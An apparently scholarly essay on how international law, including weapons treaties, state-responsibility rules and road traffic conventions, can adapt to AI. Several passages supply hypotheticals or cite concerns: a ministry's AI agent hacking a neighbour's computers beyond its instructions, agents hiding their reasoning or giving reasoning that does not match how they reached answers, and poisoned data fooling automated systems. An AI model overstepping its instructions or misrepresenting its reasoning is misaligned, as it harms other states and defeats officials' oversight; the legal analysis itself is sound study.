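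Better monitoring could change states' incentives in ways that interpretation can't. If each side can check that the other is keeping a promise, it has less reason to break its own for fear of falling behind, so there is reason to doubt that AI's indirect effects on treaties must all be harmful. But the same tools might fail where states need them most. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a half-joking interview with himself, Maas would automate only the parts of international law that nobody contests. He also mentions that poisoned data could fool an automated system, and that there is a trade-off between transparency and security. A government that lets others inspect its military software may show them how to defeat it.

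### The 2025 book and its critics

Chapter 5 of Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), "Governance Disruption: How AI Changes International Law", keeps the division into development, displacement and destruction. According to Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas traces destruction to the law's inability to adapt, either because political interests block change or because the concepts fit poorly. Cyberweapons, for example, fit poorly because they have no clear physical signature. Maas also warns that people may use AI as an "anti-law weapon", to manipulate public opinion or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. This extends the 2021 idea of an asymmetric weapon, and it means that AI can damage the law even if every existing rule covers it well.

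The book's main advice to lawmakers is to regulate the social changes that AI causes rather than the technology itself. Rayón-Viña explains that Maas pictures AI in four layers, from the bottom up: computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities in particular fields, and the effects on how people behave and who holds power. One can analyze a treaty's definitions the same way. In the dispute over lasers, Sofaer tied the definition to components, while the traditional reading tied it to purpose.

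Maas gives an example of what can happen to a rule written at the bottom layer. The United States used a measure of computing speed to decide which machines counted as supercomputers, and revised the threshold six times between 1991 and 2001. The threshold rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original.

One government could revise the figure on its own. If the figure were in a treaty, each revision would need the parties' agreement, unless they had given some body the power to update it. No theory of evolving meaning would allow 195 to be read as 85,000.

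Writing rules about effects has a drawback too. Rayón-Viña says it is hard to draft technology-neutral law that is general enough to last and precise enough for people to apply consistently. A ban on "destabilising" uses of AI might never go out of date, but rival governments would disagree about almost every case. She also doubts that many public administrations have the expertise Maas's approach requires, and she finds the book too long.

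Her most important criticism concerns power. She finds Maas's diagnosis clear but thinks he gives less detail about why those who gain from secrecy or rapid change would accept limits on themselves. That question most needs an answer if the hardest part of indirect disruption is that states stop wanting the rules. Maas partly answers it in his self-interview, where he says that the political conditions for governing technology have shifted suddenly before and can do so again. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't explain what a negotiator could offer a reluctant government. Maas also concedes that the book leaves many questions open.

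### A treaty that leaves room for later agreements

States that can't solve a problem by interpreting a treaty may be slow to try amending it. *Treaty Stasis* describes the danger of reopening a successful treaty to fix one provision. Other parties may delay the amendment while they try to renegotiate something else, and if only some of them accept the change, different rules will apply between different states. Open-textured treaties let lawyers accommodate change less formally, which is part of the appeal of evolutive interpretation.

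Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for planning later agreements from the start. They propose a framework convention on AI, a treaty in which states first accept broad duties and then specify them in further treaties, usually called protocols. Under the usual alternative, a piecemeal approach, states regulate one part of a larger problem as it stands when they negotiate, and set up no procedure for dealing with the rest.

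A framework convention normally states its objectives and sets general commitments, which bind the parties even while they are vague. It also creates permanent bodies, such as a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat, to coordinate the parties' work and negotiate protocols. The 1992 climate convention is a well-known example.

This design deals with the consent objection because a protocol binds only states that agree to it. But a government can join the convention, take part in every conference and still refuse every protocol. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective.

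They therefore recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific obligations where states already agree. Their model is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whose parties set detailed rules on moving waste across borders and left liability for a later protocol. They also cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's argument that permanent bodies assure members of a place in future talks and make it harder for states to choose new negotiating partners for each issue. This gives a state some reason to stay involved even when it dislikes a particular rule, a modest incentive but a stronger one than interpretation alone offers.

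Military AI would be a hard subject for such a convention. Villalobos and Maas note that the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI makes exceptions for national security and national defence, so it largely leaves out military AI, the subject Maas began with in 2019. They also regard its restricted membership as a weakness, since states outside the original group can join only with the parties' unanimous consent. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's earlier cybercrime convention partly because it didn't help negotiate it.

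A global convention might begin with firm rules on civilian AI and only a general duty to limit the dangers of military AI. That duty would be weak, and the refusals in Spain suggest that even that may be hard to get. But if states did accept it, later interpreters would have a broad term in a long-lasting treaty, which evolutive interpretation needs.

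## Which existing rules can cover AI

The law of war is a natural place to look for existing rules that cover AI, because broad terms in its long-lasting treaties already govern much of what armies do. The rules on state responsibility, road traffic and AI development differ widely in their wording. For each area of law, the main questions are whether the wording already covers AI, whether its meaning would have to change, and who could settle a disagreement.

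### Who decides on an attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and sets detailed rules on how armies may conduct attacks. More than 170 states are parties. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they accept some of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, is a new weapon in the sense those words had in 1977. As with the electric barge, the words apply to a new object without changing their meaning. No one has settled how much a weapon must change to count as new again if its software keeps learning after the review or the manufacturer updates it every month.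 The state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. Article 36 doesn't prohibit any weapons, so reviewers have to apply other rules.

The most important of these, Article 57, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

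Suppose an officer sends a drone to spend one hour searching ten square kilometres of empty desert for tanks, and it destroys a tank the officer never saw. The officer still decided on the attack in the ordinary sense, and could check beforehand whether civilians were likely to be there. Suppose instead that the officer releases a hundred drones over a populated province for a month. If the whole month is one attack, the officer decided on it without knowing what the drones would hit. If each strike is a separate attack, no human decided on any of them. A judge could read "those who" decide on an attack to include machines, but this would change the meaning of the words and achieve little, since a court cannot try a drone.

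The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not limit how long a single attack can last or how wide an area it can cover. Much therefore depends on what counts as one attack. Under a strict reading, an officer who can't verify a month of targets in advance would breach Article 57 by releasing the drones. But the duty extends only to what is "feasible", and a government could argue that checking each target is not feasible at the speed of modern war.

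### Whether the law of war needs a new treaty

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it has long applied to weapons that act after the soldier has left, such as sea mines. A commander must choose a weapon that can be used lawfully where it will operate. If a system can't tell soldiers from civilians in a crowded city, using it there is already illegal, whatever technique its software uses. In United Nations talks, the United States has similarly argued that the law of war already provides a framework for autonomous weapons, and Russia has argued that the law needs no additions.

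A new treaty would also be hard to write. In *New Treaty Law on Autonomous Weapons*, Blank (2025) asks who would bear its obligations, which systems it would cover, and how to define duties for a capability that keeps changing. She also wants the debate to include how such systems could protect people in war. The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty showed that her questions about definitions are serious.

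A rule can cover a weapon without regulating it enough. Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* points out that states drafted Protocol I partly because warfare had changed since the Hague Regulations of 1907, especially through bombing from the air. The 1907 regulations prohibited attacking undefended towns "by whatever means", which could cover attacks by aircraft, but states still concluded that they needed much fuller rules. Similarly, the law of war already applied to landmines when many states agreed in 1997 to ban those that explode when a person comes near, though not those that a soldier sets off by remote control.

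Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty with a general duty to maintain "meaningful human control over the use of force", supported by two bans and further duties. The first ban would cover weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control. A strict reading of Article 57 could achieve part of this. The second would cover systems that pick out people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and interpretation would help much less with this ban. Existing law lets an army attack enemy soldiers and does not forbid using a heat sensor to find them. The objection to these systems is that killing people in this way violates their dignity, and a state that accepts this objection needs a new rule. The proposed treaty would also apply to policing, whereas Protocol I applies only in armed conflict.

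Critics fear that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold back useful technology. In response, Human Rights Watch cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used such a weapon in war. The protocol did not stop surgeons from using lasers or armies from using them against equipment. This precedent is encouraging but limited, as Human Rights Watch partly concedes. Blinding lasers were one narrow class of weapon, whereas autonomy could be a feature of almost any weapon.

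### The negotiations at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

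The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two European Union diplomats who said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

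Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a group of government experts to report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate is some progress, because the previous one asked the experts only for elements of an instrument. But states whose armies are likely to use these weapons have conceded very little.

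The reluctance extends to non-binding commitments. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration at the military AI summit in Spain, compared with more than 60 at the previous summit in Seoul. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

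This split also limits what interpretation can achieve. If all the parties to Protocol I agreed that Article 57 requires a person to approve each target, their agreement would count under the Vienna Convention rules, without an amendment. Russia is a party, so it can block such an agreement, much as Japan's opposition did in the whaling case. An agreement in the Geneva talks would not automatically be enough, because the treaty behind those talks has different members from Protocol I. The International Court of Justice could give a non-binding advisory opinion if the General Assembly asked for one, but several of the armies concerned would probably ignore an unwelcome answer.

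Some observers want supporters to negotiate outside the convention. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated this way, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A separate treaty also carries a legal risk, because a state that stays out could argue that no new treaty would have been needed if existing law already required human control. Supporters could reduce that risk by stating in the treaty which provisions clarify existing duties and which create new ones.

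### Whether an AI agent's acts are the state's

A rule on attacks is of little use if no state is responsible for breaking it. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is usually simple because soldiers and officials are part of state organs, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for what its organs do in an official capacity, even when they disobey orders.

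AI agents, programs that can pursue a goal with little supervision, make this harder. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that follow instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent might still breach the treaty, so the paper compares four ways to settle whether the state would be responsible. States could negotiate a special liability regime, as they have for damage by space objects, but this would be slow. They could make agents legal persons under international law, but that would separate the agent from the state that should be responsible for it. They could make agents legal persons under national law and designate them as state organs. The paper prefers the fourth option, in which agents have no legal personality but their conduct counts as the state's.

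The last answer relies on an evolutive reading of the Articles. Articles 4 and 5 refer to a "person or entity", and the legal scholar Haataja, quoted in *Treaty-Following AI*, finds it "not difficult" to regard autonomous software as an entity. Another scholar, Pacholska, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons from the word "agent", which the Commission often uses in its commentary. But the Commission also wrote there that a state cannot act without "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the word "some" is broad enough to allow for AI agents, because people always take some action in deploying, configuring and instructing them.

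That reply is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but it does little to show that the word "entity" covers software. If a human action makes the conduct an act of the state, lawyers can attribute that action to the state and treat the software as the means of carrying it out. When an officer fires a missile, no one needs to call the missile an entity. The companies and agencies the Commission had in mind are also made up of people, so extending the word to software would probably change its meaning. "Agent" has the same weakness, because the International Court of Justice defined it in 1949 as "any person through whom" an organization acts.

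The two routes can lead to different results when an agent does something nobody intended. For example, a trade ministry might tell its agent to find out what a neighbouring country will offer in negotiations, expecting it to read the newspapers, and the agent might break into the neighbour's government computers instead. If the agent counts as a state organ, Article 7 makes the break-in the state's act, just as if a disobedient spy had done it. If the agent is only a tool, the neighbour has to show that deploying it breached an obligation. This may be easy if the officials were careless, since states have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other states, but it would be harder if they had tested the agent thoroughly.

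*Treaty-Following AI* offers two further arguments that do not depend on the agent's formal status. An agent might be "completely dependent" on the state, which supplies its computing power, or it might act under the state's "effective control", because officials instruct it and can shut it down. The paper acknowledges a tension with one of its reasons for wanting treaty-following agents, which is that other agents may behave lawlessly. It argues that a state can control software more directly with an off switch than it can control a militia with threats. But the switch helps only if someone notices in time, and an agent could finish the break-in before any official did. Article 8, the basis for the control argument, also refers only to a "person or group of persons".

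A more basic difficulty is that the Articles aren't a treaty. No parties agreed on the word "entity", so evolutive interpretation in the strict sense does not apply. The Articles matter because states and courts accept them as a statement of customary law. Showing that AI agents' acts are now attributable to states therefore requires evidence of what states do and accept as law. The paper cites a 2022 report by the Geneva expert group, which affirmed that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. But this largely repeats Article 1, under which a state is responsible for each of its wrongful acts, and does not settle when a machine's conduct is an act of the state.

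A court could settle the question in a particular case, and other courts might follow. States could settle it sooner by agreement, since Article 55 allows special rules to displace the general ones. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that all four of its answers would involve some new law, and it recommends that states include rules on attribution in any treaty their AI agents are to follow.

### Cars without drivers

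The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires "every moving vehicle" to have a driver and defines a driver as a "person who drives". Articles 8 and 13 require the driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. The negotiators wanted common traffic rules so that people could drive safely across borders, and they had no reason to think about self-driving cars.

Interpretation partly adapted these rules to automated cars. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, argued in 2012 that a similar duty in the older 1949 road traffic convention was probably met if a human could intervene. In 2016 the United Nations forum on road safety accepted that experimental cars could comply with the 1968 convention if a person was ready and able to take control, even from outside the car. On this view, "driver" keeps its meaning and includes a person who can take control remotely. The reading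 does not cover cars operating with no person watching the road.

Going further would require reading "person" to include software, or perhaps the company that made it. The American road safety agency did something similar in 2016, when it told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver for certain vehicle standards. But the agency could act alone because it was interpreting its own country's rules. Under the convention, police and courts in dozens of countries might have reached different answers, and a car could have become illegal when it crossed a border.

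The parties therefore amended the convention twice. The first amendment, in force since 2016, accepted systems that help to drive the car if they meet international technical standards, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The second, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022. Under it, the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its operation. By using the word "deemed", the drafters left "driver" meaning a person and created an exception for cars without one. The exception applies only in states whose own rules allow such cars.

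The presumption in the International Law Commission's Conclusion 7(3) that parties are interpreting their treaty does not apply when they openly amend it. Amendment was also fairly easy here. A proposed change to the convention takes effect unless at least a third of the parties object or ask for a conference within a year. Silence counts as acceptance, but a state that rejects the change within that year is not bound by it. In the Geneva weapons talks, by contrast, a single objection is enough to block agreement. States also had a common interest in selling and using the cars, and none feared that agreeing could cause it to lose a war.

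### Limits on advanced AI

No widely accepted treaty has a term that a court could plausibly read as limiting how capable an AI system may become. Some treaties do cover what people might do with one. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production". If scientists used AI to design a virus as a weapon, the ban would cover the virus without any change in the meaning of the treaty's words. It would not cover the general-purpose model they used, because the model is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed to use one as a weapon.

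The nearest thing to a general rule is the customary duty of states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other states. A government that let a company run a plainly dangerous system might breach this duty. Some lawyers doubt that it covers harm done through computer networks, because the International Law Commission's work on transboundary harm concerned "physical consequences". However, *Treaty-Following AI* cites legal scholar Talita Dias's view that most states that have addressed the question apply the duty online too. The standard of reasonable care can become stricter over time, as can the standard for "necessary" measures in the Law of the Sea convention. But it would be hard to derive from the duty a ban on training a particular model before any harm had occurred, and governments would disagree about what was reasonable.

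The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI addresses the subject much more directly. Its parties must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. They must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply most directly to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private companies, a state may apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

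Besides the exceptions for national security and defence, the convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test in which a powerful model could reach outside computers. The state would then have to manage the risk, but nothing in the text would require it to stop the training or limit the model's abilities. "Certain uses" can't easily mean "development" when the drafters dealt with development separately and mostly excluded it from the convention's scope. The parties chose to leave this gap, so an evolutive reading would have little basis.

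People who want limits have therefore proposed new agreements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent signatories backed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours they would never allow. Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a ban on "dangerous" AI, but it would need regular revision, as the American limits on supercomputers did.

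*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could agree to limit very rapid automated AI research, or agents' ability to hide their reasoning from people. They could also ban attacks on critical infrastructure and support for coups. Leading countries might promise others a share of the benefits in return. The paper predicts that the trade-off between transparency and security will hamper monitoring, and it proposes treaty-following agents partly to get around this. If each side could verify that the other's agents refuse to break the treaty, inspectors might need to see less of what the agents do.

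*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write far more detailed treaties, since AI agents can read very long documents. These treaties could include reserve rules for technologies that may appear later. This approach runs against the reliance on broad terms that evolutive interpretation encourages. The paper acknowledges that governments may lack the time or the will to negotiate such texts, and that longer treaties can contain more contradictions. It also describes present-day agents as too unreliable for the scheme. Their stated reasoning doesn't always match how they reached an answer, and an agent trained to please its government may choose the reading that suits it. Two states' agents could then read the same clause in opposite ways, so the paper recommends that independent human experts have the final say.
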